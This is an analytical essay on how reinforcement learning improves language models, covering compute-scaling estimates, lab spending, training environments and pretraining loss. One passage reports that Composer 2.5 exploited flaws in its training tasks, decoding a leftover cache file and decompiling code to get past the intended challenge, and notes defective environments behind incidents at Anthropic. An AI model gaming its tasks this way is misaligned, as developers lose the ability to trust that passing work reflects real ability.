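If RL only makes a base model's likely answers more likely, a better sampling method should achieve the same thing without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by sharpening the base model's distribution, raising probabilities to a power α as in the chess analysis, but over whole answers. With α = 4, the value used in the paper, an answer that was twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature, a standard setting, instead sharpens each next-token choice separately. Suppose a model begins an answer with A 40% of the time and always continues the same way. It begins with B 60% of the time and then picks evenly among three continuations. With α = 2, sharpening only the first choice reduces A's share to 31%, but sharpening whole answers raises it to 57%, because A leads to the single most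 likely answer.

Nobody can compute the sharpened distribution directly, since that would require adding up the probabilities of every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly picking a random point in a draft, rewriting everything after it, and deciding whether to keep the new version. The decision depends on the probability the base model assigns to each version, and the method never checks whether an answer is right.

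| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened whole answers | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on maths problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, sharpening the base model's distribution over whole answers recovered 87% of RL's gain, and just lowering the temperature recovered 67%. Much of what RL appeared to teach was therefore a preference for answers that were already more likely under the base model. Sharpening also beat RL at programming, which wasn't part of the RL training. It kept the variety of the base model's answers, so its pass@k was higher than the RL-trained model's.

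The method generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, for answers averaging 679 tokens. This multiple grows with answer length, so at the same settings a 6,500-token answer would take about 85 times as many. The method needs this extra computation for every question, whereas a developer runs RL training once. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster by developing several candidate answers in parallel.

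Sharpening did much worse in a later test with stronger RL and harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that on MATH500, sharpening recovered only 18% to 27% of RL's gain across three models. Part of the difference from the earlier test arises because they measured the gain from a base model already sampled at a fairly low temperature. On AIME, sharpening gave no consistent improvement, and the share of the 4-billion-parameter model's responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. If RL only sharpened the base model, this method should have come closer to matching RL.

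### What RL changes in a model

To see where the rest of the gain comes from, Zhang and colleagues let the base model write answers and used the RL-trained model's choice only where the two models preferred different next tokens. The models differed at about 4% of positions, and using the RL-trained model's choices there recovered 90.5% of RL's pass@1 gain on AIME. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain.

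The other choices were harder to imitate. RL-trained models often write "Wait" before checking their work, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the base model's accuracy by more than half. In the successful answers the researchers examined, most of the replaced tokens were ordinary words, so the gain seems to come from choosing tokens that suit the context.

The mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model. The RL-trained model had therefore learned choices that were useful on more problems than its pass@256 suggests, but its answers varied too little to make full use of them. The mixture runs both models at every token, so it is useful for diagnosis but not as a replacement for RL that takes less compute.

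RL also leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that RL changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters across ten models and seven algorithms. The changes were spread across nearly all the weight matrices and were nearly full-rank, so no low-rank adapter could reproduce them exactly. Thinking Machines Lab showed that a rank-1 adapter can still learn equally well. This is possible because different changes to the weights can produce the same skill. We can't tell from the number of changed weights whether an ability is new.

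RL disturbs old abilities less than SFT does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared models that had learned a new task equally well and found that those trained with RL had forgotten less. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the new model's answers on the task had moved from the base model's, measured by KL divergence. This is the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

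over the new model's answers. Suppose a question has two good answers, and the base model gives the first 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. RL will find the first far more often and reinforce it. Always giving that answer means a divergence of 1.2 nats, while SFT on examples of the second could push the model to 4.6. The same preference for nearby solutions makes it harder for RL to discover a rare but better strategy.

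Millidge estimated that mid-training takes a model about 80% of the way to its final RL checkpoint, which also suggests that RL adds relatively little. But he gave this estimate in conversation and didn't say how he measured the distance. The synthetic reasoning data used in mid-training may also come from models trained with RL. In the same conversation, Schulman said that many open-weight models learn from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude. Some of that 80% may therefore come from RL on earlier models, whose outputs the new model learns to predict.

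### What better use of existing abilities is worth

Bringing out an existing ability can be very useful. In the AIME tests, the 4-billion-parameter base model needed about four attempts to match what the RL-trained model achieved in one, and someone still has to recognise the correct answer among the four. A program can do that for a formal proof or for code with good tests, but a person who asks for legal advice usually can't. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file also can't undo the action and try again.

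Reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's outputs. Schulman observed that RL-trained models reuse the same themes and character names in fiction. In research, where one good idea among hundreds of attempts may be enough, a drop in pass@256 could matter more than a rise in pass@1.

On long tasks, new abilities become harder to distinguish from old ones. In the task where all 50 steps must go right, suppose RL raises the reliability of each step from 80% to 95%. The chance of completing the task rises from about 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 13. The base model would almost certainly fail all of 1,024 attempts, so RL would appear to add a new ability when measured by pass@1024, even though it had only made the model more consistent at steps it already usually got right.

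## What published training charts and budgets imply about cost

Frontier laboratories use far more compute than any of the controlled experiments, but they publish little about how their models improve during RL. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) estimated RL's returns from the few charts that OpenAI had released, and concluded that RL compute would have to grow about a million-fold to improve a language model as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 did. OpenAI's charts support the first part of Ord's calculation fairly well, but the million-fold figure also depends on a conversion rate between training and inference, which has much weaker support.

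### From two slopes to a factor of a million

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. The horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers, but Ord could see that each covers about a hundredfold range. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

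On a logarithmic axis, half the slope means the same gain takes twice as many powers of ten, so a gain that takes m times more inference takes m² times more RL. Ord therefore equates 3 times more inference with 10 times more RL, and 100 times more inference with 10,000 times more RL.

A chart from the launch of o3 covers a longer range, spanning three powers of ten in training compute for o1 and one more for o3. Accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% over that range, or about 15.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is close to the slope in the o1 chart.

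To compare RL with pretraining, Ord needed an exchange rate between pretraining and inference. He cites Jones's work on Hex and an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which both suggest to him that 100 times more training is worth about 1,000 times more inference. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, so

$$100\times \text{pretraining} \;\approx\; 1{,}000\times \text{inference} \;\approx\; 1{,}000^2\times \text{RL} = 1{,}000{,}000\times \text{RL}$$

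By these figures, matching an increase in pretraining takes the cube of that increase in RL. For example, matching a tenfold increase in pretraining would take a thousandfold increase in RL.

Ord illustrates the scale with Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs. Using a million times as much compute would require a million new data centres of the same size and five years of the world's electricity production.

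### How well the slopes hold up

Ord's estimate of the slope depends on how he read the axes, which OpenAI left unlabelled. If the RL chart covered only a tenfold range, the two slopes would be nearly equal. The o3 chart makes such a large misreading unlikely.

Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, odds are a fairer measure. The odds of a correct answer rise from 1/4 to 4 on the inference chart, a 16-fold increase, and about fourfold on the RL chart. Since 16 is 4 squared, the RL slope is still half the inference slope. On the o3 chart, the odds rise about 21-fold over four powers of ten, which is slightly more than half the inference slope.

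Ord had less evidence from benchmarks other than AIME. He knew of no OpenAI RL training curves for them, so he compared finished models. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and o1 needs roughly three times as many tokens to match o3, as his rule predicts. o3 also needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on tests of programming and science. But Ord didn't know how much RL went into GPT-5, and he inferred a further tenfold increase because it would fit the pattern, so the GPT-5 comparison can't confirm the rule.

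Changes of base model could distort these comparisons, but there may not have been any. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, later training produced the gains. OpenAI probably also improved its tasks and algorithms between models. If it did, part of the gain that Ord credits to compute came from better methods, and the return to compute alone is even lower than he estimates.

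RL's slope could also become steeper if developers train on more tasks. When RL used little compute, buying more compute was easier than building more good tasks, but a model that trains too long on too few tasks starts to overfit. As compute becomes the larger expense, developers have more reason to increase the number of tasks along with compute.

Longer answers may explain much of the gap between the slopes. During DeepSeek's first RL run, the average answer grew almost steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps s, total compute C grows as the square of s, so

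$$\log s = \tfrac{1}{2}\log C + \text{constant}$$

A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, it rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute. A developer could offset some of this slowdown by keeping answers short, although harder tasks limit how short they can be.

### The weak link to pretraining

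The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that 100 times more training replaces 1,000 times more inference. In Jones's experiments, ten times more training replaced about 15 times more search. At that rate, 100 times more training would replace about 225 times more inference. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000, while squaring 1,000 gives 1,000,000, so this change alone makes the final figure about 20 times smaller.

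A bigger problem is that Jones's agents learned entirely through RL, so the Hex result compares RL with inference and gives no direct evidence about pretraining. In Hex, a tenfold increase in RL training was also worth more than a tenfold increase in search. Self-play on a small board may be a poor guide to language models, but if so, its trade-off between training and inference compute shouldn't be applied to them either.

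No fixed rate can hold over a wide range. Extra tokens help a model work through a problem but can't supply a fact it never learned, whereas more pretraining often can. On Ord's slope, 1,000 times more inference would add 90 percentage points, taking a model that starts at 20% on AIME to an impossible 110%. So nobody could observe a GPT-sized step on a test like AIME.

In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, RL's best share of compute rose as budgets grew. It should have shrunk if RL needed the cube of the increase in compute that pretraining needs. The result is small-scale, but it doesn't depend on a conversion rate taken from other work. OpenAI's charts are decent evidence that RL on maths had about half the slope of inference in 2024 and 2025, but they are poor evidence for a factor of a million.

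### Whether longer answers must stay expensive

Ord's argument about cost depends less on the figure of a million. He argues that RL helps mostly by teaching a model to use longer answers well. In an example from the first reasoning models, RL noticeably improved performance at a fixed answer length, but making answers about 30 times longer improved it much more. Longer answers add to the developer's costs every time someone uses the model, whereas RL training is a one-time cost.

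One reply is that an older model given 100 times more tokens may level off while a model with more RL keeps improving, in which case no amount of inference can replace the training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that some models now keep improving with more compute per task than they used in training. Tillman calls this "compute extrapolation" and thinks it is newer than ordinary inference scaling. A comparison at equal token counts, like Ord's, would miss part of the value of RL that produced this ability. But users would still pay for the extra tokens, so this reply doesn't answer Ord's point about deployment costs.

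A developer can run an expensive model for a long time on each problem, keep the answers that pass a check, and train a cheaper model to predict them. The developer then pays for the long computation only once, during training. AlphaZero's network similarly learns to predict the moves that a slower search selects. Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories already feed logs from earlier RL runs back into later stages of training, such as mid-training.

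How much distillation saves depends on whether the cheaper model can reach the same accuracy with shorter answers. A proof that took 50,000 tokens of trial and error to find may take only 2,000 to write out, but a new problem may need just as much searching. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model without distilling from other models, arguing that imitation is a faster way to acquire intelligence but leaves the model less steerable.

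Inference capacity is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. At the 4.6-fold rate, nine months of growth would allow every answer to be three times as long if the number of questions stayed the same. Demand is also growing, so answers can lengthen by less than that.

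### Why the first increases were cheap

RL could grow enormously at first because developers started with so little of it. Let r be RL compute as a fraction of pretraining compute. Total training compute is then 1 + r times pretraining, and a tenfold increase in RL multiplies it by

$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}$$

When r is small, this is close to 1. The table covers four tenfold increases. Its last column uses Ord's rule that each increase has the same effect as tripling the tokens per answer.

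| RL compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Total multiplied by | RL is cheaper than longer answers if deployment costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 | 45 |

As an example of how the last column is calculated, suppose RL and pretraining each use one unit of compute. Scaling RL up tenfold would take 9 more units. Tripling the length of answers instead would add twice the current deployment compute over the model's lifetime. More RL therefore takes less compute than longer answers if lifetime deployment at the current answer length uses more than 4.5 units.

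Ord uses the first row to explain why the move from o1 to o3 was such a good deal. It might have raised training costs by about 9% while avoiding a threefold increase in the cost of every answer. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* likewise observes that reasoning models in general offered, for a time, gains comparable to those from larger models at a tiny fraction of the cost.

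Ord thinks RL stops being cheap at the third row. Even there, it could pay for itself in a very popular model, since Ord says that frontier developers already spend more on deployment than on training. The RL in the fourth row would make sense only if deployment cost 45 times as much as pretraining.

### What developers spend on RL

DeepSeek's first RL run used about 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending about 5% as much on post-training as on pretraining. They thought Google had probably spent less than 5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch, and more on Gemini 3, though still little compared with other laboratories. Their figures are outside estimates of post-training, which includes SFT as well as RL.

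xAI reported a much higher share. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which the bar for RL compute was about as large as the bar for pretraining. The chart had no numbers. It matters what such a chart measures, because generating rollouts uses GPUs inefficiently. A developer that splits GPU time equally between the two stages might perform about four times as many operations in pretraining. Ord thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached parity but were probably close.

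The clearest figures for 2026 come from Cursor, which trains models for its own coding tool. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor increased RL 20-fold on an unchanged pretrained model, and that post-training then used more compute than pretraining had. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor started from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. Cursor states that 85% of the total compute went into additional training and RL, almost six times as much as the base model took. Some of that additional training was next-token prediction on code, so RL's share is below 85%.

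Composer shows that a developer can find RL worthwhile well after later training has used more compute than pretraining. But Composer is a specialised model, and Cursor didn't have to pretrain the base. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times more total compute, so it evidently doesn't expect more RL on the old base to be enough.

Another tenfold increase in RL compute may also be feasible for the largest laboratories. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports a December 2026 disclosure by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that most Claude models released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ operations of training compute. If a model used exactly 10²⁶, divided equally between pretraining and RL, ten times more RL would bring the total to 5.5 × 10²⁶. Cursor describes Colossus 2, the data centre it is using with SpaceXAI, as equivalent to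 a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 10% of that peak speed, the whole run would take about 64 days. With a further tenfold increase in RL, it would take about 19 months.

### What laboratories say about returns

Developers mostly describe RL's returns as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. Microsoft AI designed its RL system for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". This addresses the worry that RL soon stalls, but Ord's lines are also log-linear, and he objects that they aren't steep enough. We can't tell from Microsoft's phrase alone how steep its climbs are.

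Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expected RL's early advantage to be temporary. In a post that Transformer quotes, he wrote that pretraining was waiting for reasoning to "catch up to log-linear returns". On this view, reasoning at first offered unusually large gains for its cost, and pretraining would become competitive again once those gains ran out. The small-base arithmetic leads to the same expectation.

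Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, evidently thinks RL can still improve models substantially. In December 2026 he responded to OpenAI's proposal that labs agree to limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he warned that if limits applied only to pretraining, companies would put more into RL, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. The warning would make little sense if more RL brought almost no benefit, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is.

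### Where the tasks come from

Training agents with RL requires environments as well as compute. Each environment combines a starting situation, tools the model can use and a way to grade the result. Developers have to build most of them from scratch, whereas pretraining could draw on the internet.

Training tasks are easiest to build for code. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated pipeline that starts with about 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects. It keeps a change only if the change makes at least one failing test pass and breaks no passing test. The model then has to write its own change that passes the same tests. After all the filters, 21,336 tasks remained, or about 5%. Other pipelines create more tasks by inserting bugs into working code. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

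Computer-use environments cost more each. More than 35 companies had entered the wider market for environments by January 2026, and some hire developers to copy the interfaces of sites such as DoorDash, often for about $20,000 per website. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies, which at that price would cost only a few million dollars, so money isn't the main obstacle for this kind of task. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* gives time as one reason OpenAI couldn't scale post-training further for GPT-5. Good data take time to design and collect, and each increase in scale needs a lot of testing.

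In 2025, as spending on RL rose, forecasters debated whether bad environments were holding models back. Some believed that laboratories had increased compute without improving the environments, so better ones would soon bring a jump in ability. Sceptics answered that laboratories had been improving environments all along, and that this had already contributed to the progress of 2024 and 2025. If so, further improvements would be needed just to keep progress at its usual pace.

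The sceptics had the better argument about timing, since steady progress normally consists of many improvements like this. But the costs suggested that developers had a lot of room to improve the quality of their tasks. A rollout of 500,000 tokens costs $7.50 at $15 per million tokens. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task in each of five training runs, that task uses $2,400 of compute. Spending that much on a task someone wrote in a few minutes would be wasteful. With a billion dollars, a laboratory could buy a million tasks at $1,000 each.

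Models can now create many of the training tasks themselves. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model began to solve most of its training problems, so it had little left to learn from them. Cursor therefore selected and created harder problems during the run, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous model. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program but leaves the rest intact. The model must rebuild the feature, and the original tests check its work.

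Adding tasks also added flaws that the model could exploit. In one case, Composer 2.5 decoded a leftover cache file to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, according to 凤凰网科技, and has evidence that defective ones contributed to recent incidents with its models. The supply of tasks therefore depends on how quickly developers can check them as well as how quickly models can write them.

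### Tasks that are cheap to repeat

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that an automatic check isn't enough if each attempt is slow or expensive. He calls a task "grindable" if a model can attempt it many times in parallel from the same starting point. For example, a thousand agents can each get an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block them if they tried to practise on its live checkout page.

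He thinks this helps explain why computer use improved more slowly than coding, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item. The comparison is only suggestive because, as he acknowledges, good visual data is also much scarcer in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. He also expects the problem to shrink as models learn to build accurate copies of websites.

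The limit is harder to avoid for tasks such as running a business or winning an election. One attempt can take months, and nobody can repeat the same situation to see whether a different decision would have worked better. DeepSeek compared 16 attempts at every maths question, but a company would need 16 similar markets to make 16 comparable attempts at launching a product. More GPUs wouldn't help much, so a curve of performance against compute leaves out the main constraint on training for such tasks, which is the time and difficulty of getting comparable attempts.

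Laboratories are betting that practice on repeatable tasks will carry over to others, such as those in business or politics. Patel regards this as an open question. He sees a hint that the carry-over is limited in a comment by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may get worse when developers train them on short contexts and then use them with long ones. That is weak evidence about business or politics, since a model may fail with long contexts for technical reasons unrelated to its skills.

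Patel's preferred solution is for models to learn from the work they do for users. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's compute goes to inference and currently does almost nothing to improve the model. One option is self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that still has a long session in its context. This needs no automatic check, but the model must have learned the right lessons during the session.

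### A forecast that can be tested

In October 2025, Ord forecast that another tenfold increase in RL compute might bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". He also judged it infeasible for further RL to deliver even one GPT-sized improvement. In the preprint's abstract, he adds that most future gains from this kind of training would require orders of magnitude more reasoning tokens, which would raise deployment costs.

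The claim about cost follows almost entirely from arithmetic once RL and pretraining use similar amounts of compute, so the claim about benefits is the one to test. A developer could take a model trained with equal amounts of RL and pretraining compute, then increase RL compute tenfold while keeping the base model, methods and answer length the same. Under Ord's rule, the gain would be no larger than the original model would get from answers three times as long. If it matched the gain from answers ten times as long, performance would rise as steeply with RL compute as with inference compute. Cursor's results don't settle this because the company changed its tasks and methods along with the amount of compute.

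Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled. That was no longer true by early 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster, according to calculations by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham. This recovery doesn't show whether Ord was right about RL, because pretraining loss doesn't depend on the RL stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But a laboratory that spends more on pretraining can also spend more on RL before RL spending matches pretraining spending.

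## Pretraining loss compared with the capability of finished models

Ord had to estimate the returns to RL from charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published how well their base models predict unseen text, and Anthropic added capability scores for the finished models. We can now compare models that were about equally good after pretraining but were trained differently afterwards. Neither company published the compute used for each model, so these results are better evidence of what each kind of training contributes than of how much compute it requires.

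### What the two companies measured

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. OpenAI keeps this code out of training, so the models can't have memorised it. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion with that model's developers, quotes them as calling the internal codebase their best held-out test. They joked that a model is its "monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code).

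GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, was about 2.7, so its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, or a perplexity of 2.1, and an unreleased model from November 2026 has a loss of 0.732.

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's record. According to 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's best internal model has reached 0.225.

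Only the trend within each company's figures is informative. They don't mean that Anthropic's models predict three times as well as OpenAI's, because each company tests on its own code, which can be more or less repetitive, and divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a line of code equally well, each with a total surprisal of 12 nats, but one splits the line into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75.

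### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan compared these losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model m an ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, and chooses them to fit the observed scores:

$$\text{score}(m,b) \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

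The constant α sets how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores, though the public scores are still a useful check.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public index, with interval |
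|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9 to 130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9 to 148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0 to 139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1 to 143.5) |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index, about as much as the best public score has risen per year since April 2024. o3 gained another 6.5 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three but scores 12 points below o3. So a base model's loss is a poor guide to the finished model's capability when developers train the models differently after pretraining.

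The table also shows that pretraining matters. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and it scores 10 points higher, although its later training may also have been better.

### RL, other training or longer answers

We can't tell from this natural experiment how much of o1's lead came from RL. Developers may also have changed the SFT data, and o1 writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The benchmark settings add to the difference, since Epoch AI ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking.

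Ordinary updates to a chat model seem to explain only a little of the gap, and most of the improvement came with reasoning. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August and November 2024, but its public score rose by only 1.5 points in six months. After seven months, o1 scored 14 points above the original GPT-4o. Anthropic gained 2.9 points between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet, neither of which had a long-thinking mode, then 7.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did.

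It is harder to tell how much of that improvement comes from RL and how much from inference compute, because much of RL's value comes from teaching a model to use long answers. Testing o1 and GPT-4o with equally long answers would help, but neither company's record includes such a test.

The scores also allow a rough comparison of returns to compute. *GPT 4.5* describes OpenAI's convention that each whole GPT number means 100 times more compute, which suggests that half a number means about ten times more. GPT-4.5 scores 11.4 points above the original GPT-4 on the public index. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, but o3 scores only 4.5 points higher. If we take these figures at face value, a tenfold increase in RL raises the score about 40% as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, close to the third that Ord's estimate implies.

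But the interval for GPT-4's score runs from 114.6 to 132.7. At the top of that range, GPT-4.5's lead would also be 4.5 points, and the two slopes would be equal. OpenAI also had two years to improve its data and methods between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, but only four months between o1 and o3. The comparison mildly supports Ord's claim that RL has worse returns, but it is far too uncertain to give a ratio.

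### The case for pretraining

Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress in compression rather than from the later methods that use it. He cites, for example, a model with a loss of about 0.76 that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). He expects further transformative capabilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70.

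The mathematical results are evidence that better pretraining matters, because years of work on reasoning models with losses near 0.90 hadn't produced comparable ones. But OpenAI had also improved its RL, and research proofs need long reasoning. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to apply its latest RL to an old base model. The threshold was also identified only after the results were known. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

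Pachocki's view is compatible with the equal-loss comparisons. GPT-4o's base model may have had a lot of unused potential, which RL and long reasoning brought out in o1 and o3. In the chess experiments, better pretraining raised both the performance after RL and the gain from further RL. If that holds for language models, a developer can improve its finished models for years without lowering pretraining loss, but a lower loss would still make further RL more productive.

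### The break in early 2026

Cotra and Denain, working with Cunningham at METR, fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The first line falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026, and the second falls by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the ratio between about 4 and 10, depending on how it fits the trend.

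Ord was concerned that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. He also raises the possibility that OpenAI didn't correct for changing its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token would rise by about 5% without the model predicting the code any worse. This would hide about 0.045 of progress before 2026, and correcting for it would reduce METR's ratio from seven to roughly four. The acceleration would still be large. Comparisons among GPT-4o, o1 and o3 wouldn't change, since all three came after the switch.

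Ord also objects that OpenAI tests on code and recent models train on more of it. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures were strongly correlated, and choosing a different one hardly changed his results. This makes the objection less likely to matter, although Ivanov couldn't run the same test on OpenAI's models.

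The acceleration may also reflect OpenAI catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated research and then used computing capacity it had built up. If so, the average over the whole period, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, is a better guide to the underlying pace. The loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year over that period, a third of the 2026 rate.

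The decline in Anthropic's loss accelerated less, which fits that explanation fairly well. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 2026, it fell from 0.250 in April to 0.225 for the best internal model in November, or about 0.043 a year. METR also sees a less distinct acceleration at Anthropic, and thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

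### Why capability scores didn't accelerate with it

Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows OpenAI's scores starting to rise much faster in 2026, though they should have if loss determined capability. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, when loss hardly changed, and 27 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, when loss fell by 0.141. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the 0.141 fall alone would have added 50 points.

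So a given fall in loss doesn't add a fixed number of points. On December 5, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens. A model could improve at this while its loss stayed the same, as o1 seems to have done. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from better use of tokens until late 2025 and more from better prediction afterwards, so the total rose fairly steadily. Pachocki's measure would miss improvements in token use, because a chain of thought doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. The three researchers published this as a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

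Falling returns to RL would also explain the pattern. If RL's contribution faded just as pretraining recovered, the index could keep rising at the same pace. The 2025 scores of OpenAI's models give this idea some support, but Anthropic's more recent scores do not.

### The acceleration of 2024

Capability growth sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate, sped up by 40% in October 2024. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat throughout this period, so better pretraining can't be the main reason its models improved.

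Epoch AI is cautious about the cause in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, noting that RL, inference compute and reasoning tokens all increased together. One of its four measures, a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2, shows no acceleration. Scores from before 2023 are also very uncertain, which makes the earlier slope less reliable. The estimated date of the acceleration is five months before o1-preview came out in September 2024, but reasoning models could still be the cause, because fitting two joined lines to a sudden jump can place the bend before the jump.

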